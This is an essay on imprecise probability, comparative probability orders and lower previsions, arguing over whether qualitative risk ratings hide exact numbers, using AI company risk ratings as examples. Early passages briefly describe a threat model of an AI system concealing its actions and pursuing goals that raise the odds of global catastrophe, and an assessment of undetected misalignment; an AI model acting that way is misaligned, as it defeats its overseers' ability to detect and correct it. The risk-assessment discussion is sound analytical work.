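# Imprecise probabilities and incomplete orderings as a reply to the claim that qualitative risk judgments hide numbers

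## The argument that qualitative risk ratings contain hidden probabilities

People who assess risks often give their conclusions in words. A security team marks a threat "medium", an engineer calls a failure "unlikely", or an AI company rates the danger from its new model as "low". Advocates of quantitative risk analysis make the implicit-numbers argument, which holds that anyone who uses such a word has already assigned a probability, and that leaving it unstated only hides it from people who might want to check it. One answer, the imprecision reply, is that a judgment in words commits its author at most to bounds on a probability, a set of probabilities or a partial order (a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked), so there may be no single number to hide. The dispute is much older than AI, but it now affects how to interpret the ratings of catastrophic risk that AI companies publish.

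One example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the restricted-access version of a model that the public can also use, with stronger safeguards, under the name Fable. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the model as "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the test results Anthropic published with the model, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with that rating.

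The rating concerns a fairly definite risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, describes an AI system that people rely on heavily, has extensive access to sensitive assets, and has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and conceal what it is doing. The worry is that such a system could take actions that "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe".

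Anthropic also distinguishes "low" from "very low". In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected "low" to "very low" in the summary of the system card for the earlier Mythos 5, to match the body of the document. In August the company raised its rating to "low". It explained in the Mythos 5.1 card that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, even though it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. The rating stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.1 in September and for Mythos 5.2 in November.

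Anthropic treats "low" and "very low" as different grades and moves between them when the evidence changes. Choosing "low" surely rules out a one-in-three chance of catastrophe, but the word doesn't specify whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million. Mowshowitz thinks these ratings usually lead to good decisions but still calls them "a function of vibes": the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment call.

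### Labels, rankings and decisions

The implicit-numbers argument has three forms. Its advocates think the hidden number is in the label, in the ranking of one risk above another, or in the decision that follows.

The simplest form of the argument is about labels. "Medium" is a position on a scale of likelihood, and that scale is probability, so "medium" is a badly stated probability. Hubbard and Seiersen's *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* describes the argument's targets, security experts who readily rate a likelihood as "medium" or "2" but wonder how anyone could put a subjective probability on the same event. The natural reply is that the "2" was subjective too, and that an expert who knew enough to choose it over a "1" or a "3" knew enough to say something about probability. The second edition of the chapter, O'Reilly's *Calibrated Estimates*, adds that research has settled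 that most people are bad at assigning probabilities and that most can learn to be very good at it. If that's right, lack of skill is a poor reason to keep using words instead of probabilities.

A popular version of the argument appears on the blog Slate Star Codex, in a story about a probability class. The teacher asks a student to suppose that his computer has a 5% chance of breaking down each month. The student protests that he has no idea whether it will break and would be making the number up. The teacher answers that even a made-up number communicates something, since a 1% chance is very different from a 99% chance. The post then argues that the 5% encodes the student's knowledge that computers rarely break in any given month, and that even if the true figure were 20%, he would have done better than by giving no information.

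The implicit-numbers argument mixes two claims. The first is that stating a number is useful, because it can go into a calculation and other people can correct it. The second is that the judgment that computers rarely break already contained the number. The argument needs the second claim, because someone could accept every practical benefit of stating a number and still think it was invented when it was stated.

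According to the ranking form of the argument, calling one risk greater than another means comparing two amounts, just as calling one person taller than another means comparing two heights. Anthropic ranked the alignment risk in August above the risk in June, so by this reasoning it must have had some amount in mind each time.

This form of the argument is stronger when the comparisons include events with known probabilities. We can ask an assessor whether catastrophe is more or less likely than ten heads in a row from a fair coin, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. If the assessor says "less", we can ask about twenty heads in a row, which has a probability of about one in a million. If the answer is now "more", the probability lies between those two figures. Asking about events in between narrows the range, eventually to one number if the assessor can always answer. The argument depends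 heavily on that condition. Theorems specify the conditions a ranking must meet before it fixes a unique probability.

Combining judgments creates a similar pressure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" in its models. (Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.) Four other claims support this one, and their headings use weaker words: "unlikely" in two and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. How do four weaker judgments combine to support a stronger one?

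Evidence is easy to combine when probabilities are explicit. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone starts with a credence of 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that two independent pieces of evidence each halve the odds. The odds fall to 1 to 8 and then to 1 to 16, which is a probability of about 6%. An advocate of hidden numbers would say that anyone who combines evidence without stating numbers is doing a similar calculation intuitively.

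The decision form of the argument doesn't depend on what anyone writes. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observe that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" when they decide whether to train or release a model. The level of risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Their example is a company that deploys a system and thereby accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon.

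The company could have waited or added another safeguard, at some cost, but it went ahead. Advocates of the argument infer that, if the company was acting reasonably, it must have thought catastrophe less probable than the break-even probability, at which the cost of a precaution equals the expected loss it prevents. One choice gives only an upper limit, but advocates add that enough choices, at enough different stakes, would reveal the exact figure.

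Koessler and colleagues supply the premise of this argument but do not draw the conclusion. They regard current estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable, and they count "only proceed if risk is deemed low" as a possible, if unusual, way to set a limit. Still, the decision form of the argument is the hardest of the three to avoid. An assessor can refuse to use labels or rank risks against each other, but a company with a finished model has to choose whether to release it, because holding it back is also a choice.

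### Credences, credal sets and partial orders

The technical terms in the imprecision reply are based on the idea of probability as degree of belief. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, someone who has worked out the chance of at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin will have a credence of 0.75 that it happens. On the standard view, a person's credences form a probability function, which assigns 1 to what is certain and 0 to what is impossible. The probability that one of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their probabilities.

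The standard view requires an exact number for every claim, which can look odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) asks what credence someone should have that the average global temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080, and why it should be, say, 0.75 rather than 0.75001. It also asks whether the rise is more or less likely than getting at least one head in two coin tosses. Many people who know a fair amount about the climate would have no answer to that question.

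The alternative is to represent someone's opinion by a credal set, the set of all probability functions compatible with their judgments or evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee in which every member has exact opinions and the person's own opinion is that of the committee as a whole. The entry also gives the example of an urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Every function in the credal set gives red a probability of 1/3, and the set includes every way of splitting the remaining 2/3 between blue and yellow. Theorists usually take a credal set to be closed and convex, which means that it includes its end points and every weighted average of its members.

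The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest. For blue, these are 0 and 2/3. The upper probability of an event is also 1 minus the lower probability that it does not happen. The lower probability of "not blue" is 1/3, from the red marbles alone, so the upper probability of blue is 1 minus 1/3, or 2/3.

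The bounds leave out some of the information in the credal set. The probability of yellow also ranges from 0 to 2/3, and someone who saw only the two ranges could miss that the probabilities of blue and yellow must add up to 2/3. If a person knew nothing about an urn, not even which colours were in it, their credal set for drawing a green marble would be vacuous, meaning that it would allow every probability from 0 to 1.

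A partial order is a ranking in which some pairs are neither ranked one above the other nor judged equal. Every member of the committee thinks "blue or yellow" more likely than red, by 2/3 to 1/3. They disagree about whether red is more likely than blue, so that pair is unranked, which is different from being tied. Suppose someone can't choose between a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on blue. If they thought the two bets equally good, raising the prize on red to $101 would make them choose red. Someone with no view about how likely blue is could remain undecided. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes indifference, which rests on a judgment that two options are equally good, from indecision, which doesn't.

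Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity, is uncertainty for which the evidence fixes no definite probabilities. Suppose a ball is drawn from an urn in which a third of the balls are known to be red but the share of blue balls is unknown. A bet on red is risky, because its probability is known to be 1/3, while a bet on blue is ambiguous. Knightian uncertainty is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risks from unmeasurable uncertainties in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). In the same year, John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* that some probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared.

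Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor uses "low" for any probability below 1 in 1,000. The credal set then contains every probability function that puts catastrophe below that threshold, and the lower probability is 0. A qualifier can raise that lower probability. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic calls the catastrophic risk from people using the model to make known chemical or biological weapons "low, but still not negligible", which seems to set a lower bound above 0 as well as an upper bound.

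Some regulators write such limits down, attaching numerical bounds to qualitative ratings. According to Koessler and colleagues, the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

### What the imprecision reply claims

People who give the imprecision reply may be making any of three claims, and they don't always say which.

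The claim that qualitative ratings contain hidden probabilities can be read as a logical one, that the judgment entails a number. But "the risk is low" does not entail that the risk is 0.0004, because the sentence would be just as true if the risk were 0.0003. It entails at most an upper bound, which is vague unless someone has defined "low". Likewise, the statement that one risk is greater than another gives their order but, on the face of it, nothing about their size.

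An advocate of hidden numbers can accept all this and still maintain the claim. "She is tall" doesn't entail that she is 183 centimetres tall, but she still has an exact height. Perhaps an assessor who writes "low" likewise has an exact credence that the word doesn't specify.

The psychological claim is that the judge often has no exact credence in mind behind the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a belief from other people's attempts to elicit it and from the believer's own access to it by introspection. A person might have an exact credence but be unable to find it. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought the interesting cases were those in which someone introspects perfectly well and finds no exact credence.

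Anthropic's rating came from an institution, and it isn't obvious that an institution has credences at all. Its staff may each have a different exact probability in mind, in which case the picture of imprecise probabilities as a committee is close to literally true.

The normative claim is that assessors sometimes shouldn't have an exact credence, whether or not they do, because the evidence doesn't support one. If someone is told that a coin lands heads with probability 2/3, then 2/3 is the right credence. If they are told only that the probability is somewhere between 2/3 and 1, any exact figure goes beyond what they were told. Kaplan takes the strong view that a person with a definite probability for every hypothesis is "not giving evidence its due" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Others think only that imprecision is allowed. Their opponents see nothing wrong with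 choosing a figure in the middle, as long as one is ready to revise it.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A forecaster who privately believes 2% and writes "low" has an exact credence that the word doesn't entail, so the logical claim holds and the psychological one fails. An assessor who has good accident statistics but has never looked at them may have only a vague opinion, although the evidence would support a precise one. And someone can feel certain that the answer is 0.4% when the data don't support such a precise figure.

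The right reply also depends on the form of the implicit-numbers argument. The logical claim directly answers the complaint that "medium" just means a number. Only the psychological claim answers the complaint that the expert must have had a number in mind, and the complaint that a responsible expert ought to have one has to be answered with the normative claim. The decision form is awkward for all three claims, because a company that has no exact credence, and perhaps shouldn't have one, still has to act.

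In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", though it still thought that its arguments probably supported the lower grade. Its explanation, that the change was meant to "reflect our increased uncertainty", fits both accounts. An advocate of hidden numbers would say that the company's credence in catastrophe rose because the new incidents gave some weight to worse possibilities, which raised the average. A defender of the imprecision reply would say that the upper probability rose while much of the credal set stayed where it was, and that the company rated the model by its upper bound.

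## What a ranking of risks implies about probabilities

We can test the ranking form of the implicit-numbers argument mathematically by looking for probability functions that would produce the same ranking of events by likelihood as a person gives. There are three possible results, and all of them occur. If exactly one function would produce the ranking, the advocate of hidden numbers is right about that ranking. If many would, the ranking gives at most bounds on the probabilities. If none would, the person wasn't ranking the events by probability.

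### De Finetti's question

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti hoped to derive the theory of probability from comparisons alone. In 1931 he proposed conditions on the relation "at least as likely as". Regoli (1998), in *Comparative Probability Orderings*, gives the usual modern version:

- **Completeness.** Of any two events, at least one is at least as likely as the other.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as likely as B, and B is at least as likely as C, then A is at least as likely as C.
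- **Non-negativity.** Every event is at least as likely as an impossible one. (The ranking also mustn't treat all events as equally likely.)
- **Additivity.** Adding the same event to both sides of a comparison leaves it unchanged, as long as the added event is incompatible with both.

In a race with exactly one winner, additivity means that someone who thinks horse 1 is at least as likely to win as horse 2 must also think that a win by horse 1 or 3 is at least as likely as a win by horse 2 or 3. The converse must also hold.

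Every probability function satisfies these conditions. De Finetti asked whether, conversely, every ranking that satisfies them matches some probability function. Snow (2005) recounts the history in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*. De Finetti had already shown that a ranking yields specific numbers if the person can also compare events with an unlimited supply of equally likely ones. In 1949 the mathematician George Polya argued that numbers should play little part in modelling belief. De Finetti replied by dropping the equally likely events and conjecturing that, for any finite set of possibilities, his conditions still guarantee a matching probability function.

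Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved him wrong in 1959. Their counterexample needs five states, which we can treat as five horses. The ranking includes these four comparisons (the last column is explained below):

| Less likely to win | More likely to win | Score of each side |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 or 3 | 7 |
| 2 or 3 | 1 or 4 | 9 |
| 1 or 5 | 3 or 4 | 12 |
| 1, 3 or 4 | 2 or 5 | 14 |

Suppose some probabilities p₁ to p₅ fit this ranking. The probabilities of the events on the left then add up to 2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅, and so do those on the right, because each horse appears equally often on both sides. But every event on the left is less likely than the one beside it, so the left sum would also have to be smaller than the right sum, which is impossible if they are equal. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, gives a ranking with all four comparisons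 reversed, and the same calculation rules it out.

To build such a ranking, we give the horses scores of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10, and rank every group of horses by its total score. The two sides of each row in the table then tie. We then break the four ties in the direction the table shows, and do the same wherever the same extra horses are added to both sides. The result still meets all of de Finetti's conditions. Slightly different scores could have produced any three of the four comparisons, so no single judgment looks wrong, and the contradiction appears only when we add up all four.

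*Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) notes that this can happen with five states but no fewer. For six states, Slinko reports 5,202 rankings that no probability function fits even loosely. A loose fit may turn a strict comparison into a tie but can't reverse it.

Snow uses bets to show what is wrong with these rankings. For each row of the table, the person chooses between $1 if the left side wins and $1 if the right side wins. They choose the right side all four times, and think these bets are better than the four they turned down. But the two sets pay the same whichever horse wins. If horse 1 wins, for example, two bets pay on each side, and if horse 2 wins, one bet pays on each side. The person has therefore misjudged the bets they hold, although they haven't lost any money.

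Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the missing condition, and *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) credits Dana Scott with restating it in terms of linear algebra in 1964. Suppose every state appears equally often in two lists of events, and each event in the first list, except the last, is ranked at least as likely as its counterpart in the second. Scott's condition requires the last event in the second list to be ranked at least as likely as the last event in the first. A ranking of finitely many events matches a probability function exactly when it is complete, non-negative and satisfies this condition.

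The repair has to cover lists of any length, and *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) shows that no finite set of conditions of this kind is enough for every number of states. Being able to rank events therefore doesn't show that you ranked them by probability.

### When the matching probability is unique

A ranking that passes Scott's test can still match many probability functions. Suppose someone thinks the winner of a three-horse race is more likely to be horse 3 than one of the other two, and more likely to be horse 2 than horse 1. If every horse has some chance, those two judgments settle the order of all eight events, but horse 3's probability could still be anything between 0.5 and 1. Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko (2011), in *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders*, note more generally that if any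 probability function matches a complete strict ranking, the ranking corresponds to a credal set.

A finite ranking fixes one probability function only if it includes enough exact ties. Regoli gives a criterion from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn for functions that give every state some chance. With n states, the person must judge n − 1 pairs of events equally likely, and the resulting equations must be independent. In a three-horse race, for instance, if horses 1 and 2 are judged equally likely to win, and horse 3 is judged as likely to win as "1 or 2", the probabilities have to be 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. A single risk has only two states, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". The only possible tie is between them, and it gives a probability of one half, so comparing the two could never reveal a hidden number such as 0.0004.

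To get such a number, the assessor has to compare catastrophe with something else. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage identified the condition needed, which he called fineness. For any event more likely than an impossible one, the full set of possibilities must be divisible into finitely many pieces, none more likely than that event. Together with de Finetti's conditions, this guarantees that exactly one probability function never reverses any of the assessor's comparisons, although it may give equal probabilities to events the assessor ranks differently.

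Coin tosses show how fineness lets a ranking narrow down a probability. Suppose an assessor thinks a catastrophe is more likely than getting one of three specified sequences in ten fair tosses, but less likely than getting one of four. There are 1,024 equally likely sequences, so the assessor's probability for the catastrophe lies between 3/1,024 and 4/1,024. Each extra toss halves this range, as long as the assessor can still make the comparison.

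Fineness is easy to satisfy, since anyone can imagine more coin tosses. Completeness is more demanding because it now covers every comparison between catastrophe and a set of coin sequences. One way to distinguish a risk of 0.0004 from one of 0.0003 is to ask an assessor whether catastrophe is more or less likely than getting one of three named sequences out of the 8,192 that thirteen tosses can produce. I doubt many people who rate a risk as "low" have a view about that.

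Keynes's view that some probabilities can't be compared is an objection to completeness. *Logics of Imprecise Comparative Probability* (Ding, Holliday and Icard, 2021) quotes his example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Rain may then be neither more likely than no rain, nor less likely, nor equally likely. In *The Measurement of Belief*, Suppes (1974) argued that pure rationality doesn't require the assumptions that produce exact probabilities, and offered weaker ones that give upper and lower probabilities. By contrast, *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) derives a unique probability function from comparative judgments while assuming less about rationality. But if several functions match a person's ranking, no derivation can single one out unless the person makes the extra comparisons or has some reason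 why they ought to.

### Five ranked scenarios

Risk assessors seldom rank every combination of events. More often, they list a few scenarios in order of likelihood. Suppose a catastrophe could come about in exactly one of five ways, and an assessor ranks their probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ ≥ p₄ ≥ p₅. Assume for now that the catastrophe happens, so the five probabilities add up to 1.

The credal set contains every probability function that respects this order. Its extreme points, the members that are not averages of other members, are the five uniform distributions over the first one, two, three, four and five scenarios:

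| Equal split over | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scenario | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| First four | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| All five | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| **Range** | **0.2 to 1** | **0 to 1/2** | **0 to 1/3** | **0 to 1/4** | **0 to 1/5** |

These five are enough because every distribution that fits the ranking is a weighted average of them. The k-th row has weight k(pₖ − pₖ₊₁), counting p₆ as 0. The ranking guarantees that no weight is negative, and the weights add up to p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅, which is 1. For example, the probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0.5. An average can't lie outside the values that go into it, so the largest and smallest entries in each column are the bounds. Regoli notes that with finitely many states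 the compatible probabilities always have finitely many extreme points, so the same method works for other lists of comparisons.

These bounds are very wide. The top scenario could be certain, or it could be exactly as likely as the bottom one.

If the catastrophe is not assumed to happen, "no catastrophe" becomes a sixth possibility, which a typical list of risks leaves unranked. Its probability could then be 1, which would make all five scenarios impossible. The top scenario's lower bound therefore falls from 0.2 to 0, and no scenario or group of scenarios has a positive lower bound. The upper bounds don't change. Ranking "no catastrophe" above each of the five scenarios helps only a little. It caps the top scenario at 1/2, but the total probability of catastrophe could still be as high as 5/6.

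The ranking also leaves many comparisons between groups open. Harrison-Trainor, Holliday and Icard, in *Inferring Probability Comparisons*, worked out exactly which comparisons follow from a ranking of single states. One group is guaranteed to be at least as likely as another if we can pair every member of the second with a different member of the first that is at least as likely. In our list, scenarios 1 and 4 together are therefore at least as likely as 2 and 5 together. The ranking doesn't determine how scenario 1 compares with 2 and 3 together, because scenario 1 can't be paired with both.

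Their example is a driver collecting a friend from an airport without knowing which airline the friend took. The driver thinks United is more likely than Delta, Delta more likely than Southwest, and American more likely than Frontier. One terminal serves United and American, and the other serves Delta, Southwest and Frontier. An older rule in linguistics and computer science allowed United to be paired with both Delta and Southwest, and so favoured the first terminal. But the probabilities might be 40% for United, 30% for Delta, 20% for Southwest, 7% for American and 3% for Frontier, which would make the second terminal more likely, by 53% to 47%. Someone who has ranked individual risks faces the same problem when deciding which group of risks deserves more attention.

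### What a further judgment adds

A little extra information can tighten these bounds a lot. If the assessor keeps the ranking of the five scenarios and puts the total probability of catastrophe between 1% and 5%, the top scenario must account for at least a fifth of the total, so its probability is between 0.2% and 5%. The second is at most 2.5%, and the fifth at most 1%. The limits on the total restore a positive lower bound for the top scenario, though its upper bound is still 25 times its lower one.

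Comparing a scenario with an anchor, an event of known probability, can also limit the probabilities in a ranking. If the assessor says that the top scenario is less likely than ten heads in a row, then each of the five has a probability below 1 in 1,024, and their total is below about 0.5%. If the assessor instead says that the second scenario is more likely than ten heads in a row, then the top two each have a probability above 1 in 1,024. Anchors are the best tool an advocate of numbers has here, because each comparison is easy to make and limits several probabilities at once.

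Some assessors rank risks by probability times severity, and such a ranking limits the possible ratios between the probabilities. Suppose risk A would kill 1,000 people and risk B would kill 100,000. An assessor who ranks A above B by expected deaths is committed to A being at least 100 times as likely as B. If A and B were the only ways a catastrophe could happen, A would account for at least 99% of its probability. An assessor who ranks B above A is committed only to A being at most 100 times as likely as B. If that assessor also thinks A is more likely than B, the two rankings and the severity estimates together imply that A is between 1 and 100 times as likely.

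Regoli calls a ranking of this kind a comparative prevision, meaning a comparison of what someone expects on average, and the theory of comparative probability extends to it. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, shows how to set out the logic of judgments such as "at least three times more likely". But a ratio doesn't determine the probabilities themselves, since 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 have the same ratio as 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million. If the assessor has no figures for severity, even the ratio has no numerical bound.

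### Rankings with gaps

A set of probability functions, rather than a single one, can represent a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. It does so when A is ranked at least as likely as B if and only if every function in the set gives A at least as high a probability as B.

Ríos Insua in 1992, and Alon and Lehrer in 2014, proved which rankings of finitely many events have such a representation. They dropped completeness but needed a stronger version of Scott's condition, for a reason illustrated by an example from Harrison-Trainor and colleagues. In a six-horse race, suppose someone judges "4 or 5" at least as likely as "1 or 2", "5 or 6" at least as likely as "2 or 3", and "4 or 6" at least as likely as "1 or 3". Together, these judgments imply that two copies of "4, 5 or 6" are at least as likely as two copies of "1, 2 or 3", so "4, 5 or 6" must be at least as likely as "1, 2 or 3".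 Under Scott's original condition, anyone with a complete ranking must accept this conclusion, but a person who leaves pairs unranked could avoid it. The stronger condition allows for repeated copies, so the conclusion follows for incomplete rankings too. The philosopher Richard Bradley proved a related theorem in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017).

There is also an argument that a rational person's comparisons should fit some set of probability functions. Ding and colleagues describe a result by Icard about people who will pay a little to have a prize depend on the event they think more likely. Such people can be forced into a choice that is worse than an available alternative, however things turn out, if and only if no set of probability functions fits their judgments. They can therefore avoid this without comparing every pair of events. Whether gaps in someone's preferences between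 acts cause other trouble is a separate question.

These theorems give the imprecision reply a respectable mathematical basis, but they don't show that anyone who ranks risks has a credal set in mind. Ding and colleagues give an example with two states. One person is certain that the first state has probability 1/3, while another allows both 1/3 and 1/2. Both rank the second state at least as likely as the first, and neither accepts the reverse, so their "at least as likely" rankings are identical. They differ only on whether the second state is definitely more likely, since the second person allows for a tie. The same "at least as likely" ranking can therefore come from an exact credence or from a range.

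### What survives of the ranking argument

The advocate of hidden numbers compared ranking risks with comparing heights. Harrison-Trainor and colleagues use a similar comparison, with a balance scale, which shows where the argument fails. Weighing five stones against each other gives their order, but finding their weights in grams takes a set of standard weights, which do the same job as the coin tosses. We believe the stones had exact weights all along partly because a good balance gives a result however fine the standard weights are, and because other instruments give the same weights. If an assessor can compare catastrophe with ten heads in a row and with twenty, but not with anything in between, they might still have an exact credence, but we have no similar reason to believe so, and the ranking isn't evidence for it.

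The advocate is also right that people who rank risks take on commitments they may not have noticed, including comparisons between groups, limits on ratios and ceilings on probabilities. They can also contradict themselves in ways that no single comparison reveals, as the five-horse example shows. So an assessor can't rank risks and then claim that the ranking has nothing to do with probability. An assessor who has ruled out a one-in-three chance by calling a risk "low" has already compared that risk with a known probability, and it is reasonable to ask for a few more such comparisons.

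Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" shows how little a ranking implies without those extra comparisons. Even if each rating stands for a single probability, the change implies only that the August probability was higher than the June one. It could have risen from one in a million to two in a million, or from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. If the company published a numerical boundary between the two grades, that number would be an upper bound on the June probability and a lower bound on the August one.

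## Lower previsions: probability bounds from buying and selling prices

A ranking of risks usually leaves their probabilities open, but it is natural to infer a probability from an exact price. For example, if an assessor values a ticket that pays $1 after a major incident at exactly 15 cents, the inferred credence is 15%. De Finetti used prices this way in *La prévision* (1937), and his betting argument is still the best-known argument that a rational person's credences must be exact probabilities.

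### One price for buying and selling

You name a price for a ticket that pays €1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. An opponent then decides whether you buy or sell at that price, and how many tickets change hands. In Wheeler's example in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, the price is 70 cents, so you must be willing either to buy the ticket for 70 cents or to sell it for 70 cents and owe €1 if the event happens. You also name prices for tickets on other events, and the opponent can combine these bets however they like.

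If your prices don't behave like probabilities, an opponent can choose a set of bets, which philosophers call a Dutch book, that makes you lose money whatever happens. Suppose tickets pay $1 if the named incident happens, and at most one of a minor and a major incident can happen. You price a ticket on a minor incident at 50 cents, one on a major incident at 10 cents, and one on "minor or major" at 70 cents. The opponent buys the first two from you for 60 cents and sells you the third for 70. You lose 10 cents whether or not there is an incident, because any $1 you owe on the first two tickets is matched by $1 you collect on the third. Given your first two prices, you can avoid a sure loss only by pricing the third ticket at 60 cents. If you had priced it at 55 cents, the opponent would have reversed all three trades and you would have lost 5 cents.

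That is the addition rule for probabilities. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, gives similar proofs that no price can be negative and that a ticket on a certainty must cost exactly $1. He adds a converse theorem, which Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955, that nobody can make a Dutch book against prices that obey the probability rules. Without this theorem the argument would be worthless, since everyone might be open to a Dutch book.

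By the same reasoning, someone who thinks qualitative judgments hide numbers can argue that an assessor who writes "low" must have some price for a ticket that pays out if the catastrophe happens, and that this price is the hidden number.

But the argument assumes a single price for each ticket. In Hájek's statement of the assumption, your highest buying price equals your lowest selling price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* on imprecise probabilities says that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. This is a strong assumption, since someone who won't pay 15 cents for a ticket on a major incident may not want to sell one for 15 cents either. De Cooman points out in *A gentle introduction to imprecise probability models and their behavioural interpretation* that naming one price means choosing between buying and selling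 at practically every price.

The theorem assumes that a person has single, exact prices and restricts how those prices fit together. It gives no reason to think that the person has such prices.

### Separate buying and selling prices

C.A.B. Smith dropped the premise in 1961 by letting people name different prices for buying and selling. In the stock market, too, bid and ask prices needn't be equal, as Halpern (2018) notes in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*. Peter Williams worked out a more general theory in a 1975 report, which, according to *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011), remained unpublished until 2007. Peter Walley developed the theory in much more detail in a 1991 book.

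In Wheeler's version of the example, you will pay up to 30 cents for the €1 ticket and sell it for 70 cents or more. At prices in between, you don't have to do either.

Walley's theory covers gambles, his term for uncertain rewards with bounded payoffs. A gamble f assigns a payoff, possibly negative, to each possible outcome. Its lower prevision, L(f), is the highest price you are committed to paying for it, and its upper prevision, U(f), is the lowest price at which you are committed to selling it. (Strictly, you will buy at any price below L(f), and the theory leaves open what you do at L(f) itself.) Selling f for 70 cents is the same deal as buying −f for −70 cents, so U(f) = −L(−f), and you only need to list lower previsions. When the gamble is a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens, L and U are the event's lower and upper probabilities.

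In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Miranda illustrates the definitions with Jack, a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn. A green ball wins €10,000, a red ball €5,000 and a black ball nothing. If Jack knows only that the urn contains no black balls, he should pay up to €5,000 to play, since he can't win less than that. He should sell his unknown prize for anything above €10,000. His evidence doesn't require him to buy or sell at prices between those two.

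Prices can also express judgments that people normally make in words. Wheeler lists translations, including those below. E stands for a ticket that pays 1 if E happens, so E − F is a gamble that wins 1 if E happens and loses 1 if F does.

| Judgment | Commitment |
|---|---|
| E is probable | L(E) ≥ 1/2 |
| The odds against E are at least 3 to 1 | U(E) ≤ 1/4 |
| E is at least as probable as F | L(E − F) ≥ 0 |
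| E is at least twice as probable as F | L(E − 2F) ≥ 0 |

If "low" again means any probability below 1 in 1,000, someone who rates a catastrophe "low" is willing to sell a $1,000 ticket on it for anything over $1. The rating doesn't commit them to buying the ticket, however low the price. A rating such as Anthropic's "low, but still not negligible" would also commit them to buying at some price, presumably a very small one.

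### Avoiding sure loss and coherence

Two prices give a person more freedom than one, but Walley's theory still sets two tests. The first is avoiding sure loss. For every list of gambles f₁, …, fₙ that you have priced, with repeats allowed, there must be at least one outcome ω in which buying them all doesn't lose you money:

max over ω of Σ [fᵢ(ω) − L(fᵢ)] ≥ 0

Jack fails this test when the host offers him a second prize on the same draw, worth nothing for green, €5,000 for red and €9,000 for black. He agrees to pay €5,000 for the first prize and €5,500 for the second, a total of €10,500 for two prizes that together pay at most €10,000.

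The second test, coherence, is stricter. Your price for one gamble mustn't be lower than the price that your other commitments already imply. For any gambles f₀, f₁, …, fₙ and any whole number m ≥ 0:

max over ω of { Σ [fᵢ(ω) − L(fᵢ)] − m[f₀(ω) − L(f₀)] } ≥ 0

If this maximum were negative, buying f₀ at slightly more than L(f₀) would leave you better off in every outcome than a set of purchases you already accept, so you should be willing to pay more for f₀ than you said. Setting m to zero gives the first test again.

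Jack later lowers his price for the second prize to €4,000 and says he would sell it for €6,000 but no less. He is now safe from a sure loss but still inconsistent. Selling the second prize for €5,000 would change his wealth by +5,000, 0 or −4,000 for green, red and black. He already accepts buying the first prize for €5,000, which would change his wealth by +5,000, 0 or −5,000. The sale is better than that purchase for black and equal to it for green and red, so he ought to accept €5,000 for the second prize.

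De Cooman compares the tests with logic. Someone who faces a sure loss has contradicted themselves, while someone who is merely incoherent has failed to draw a conclusion from what they believe.

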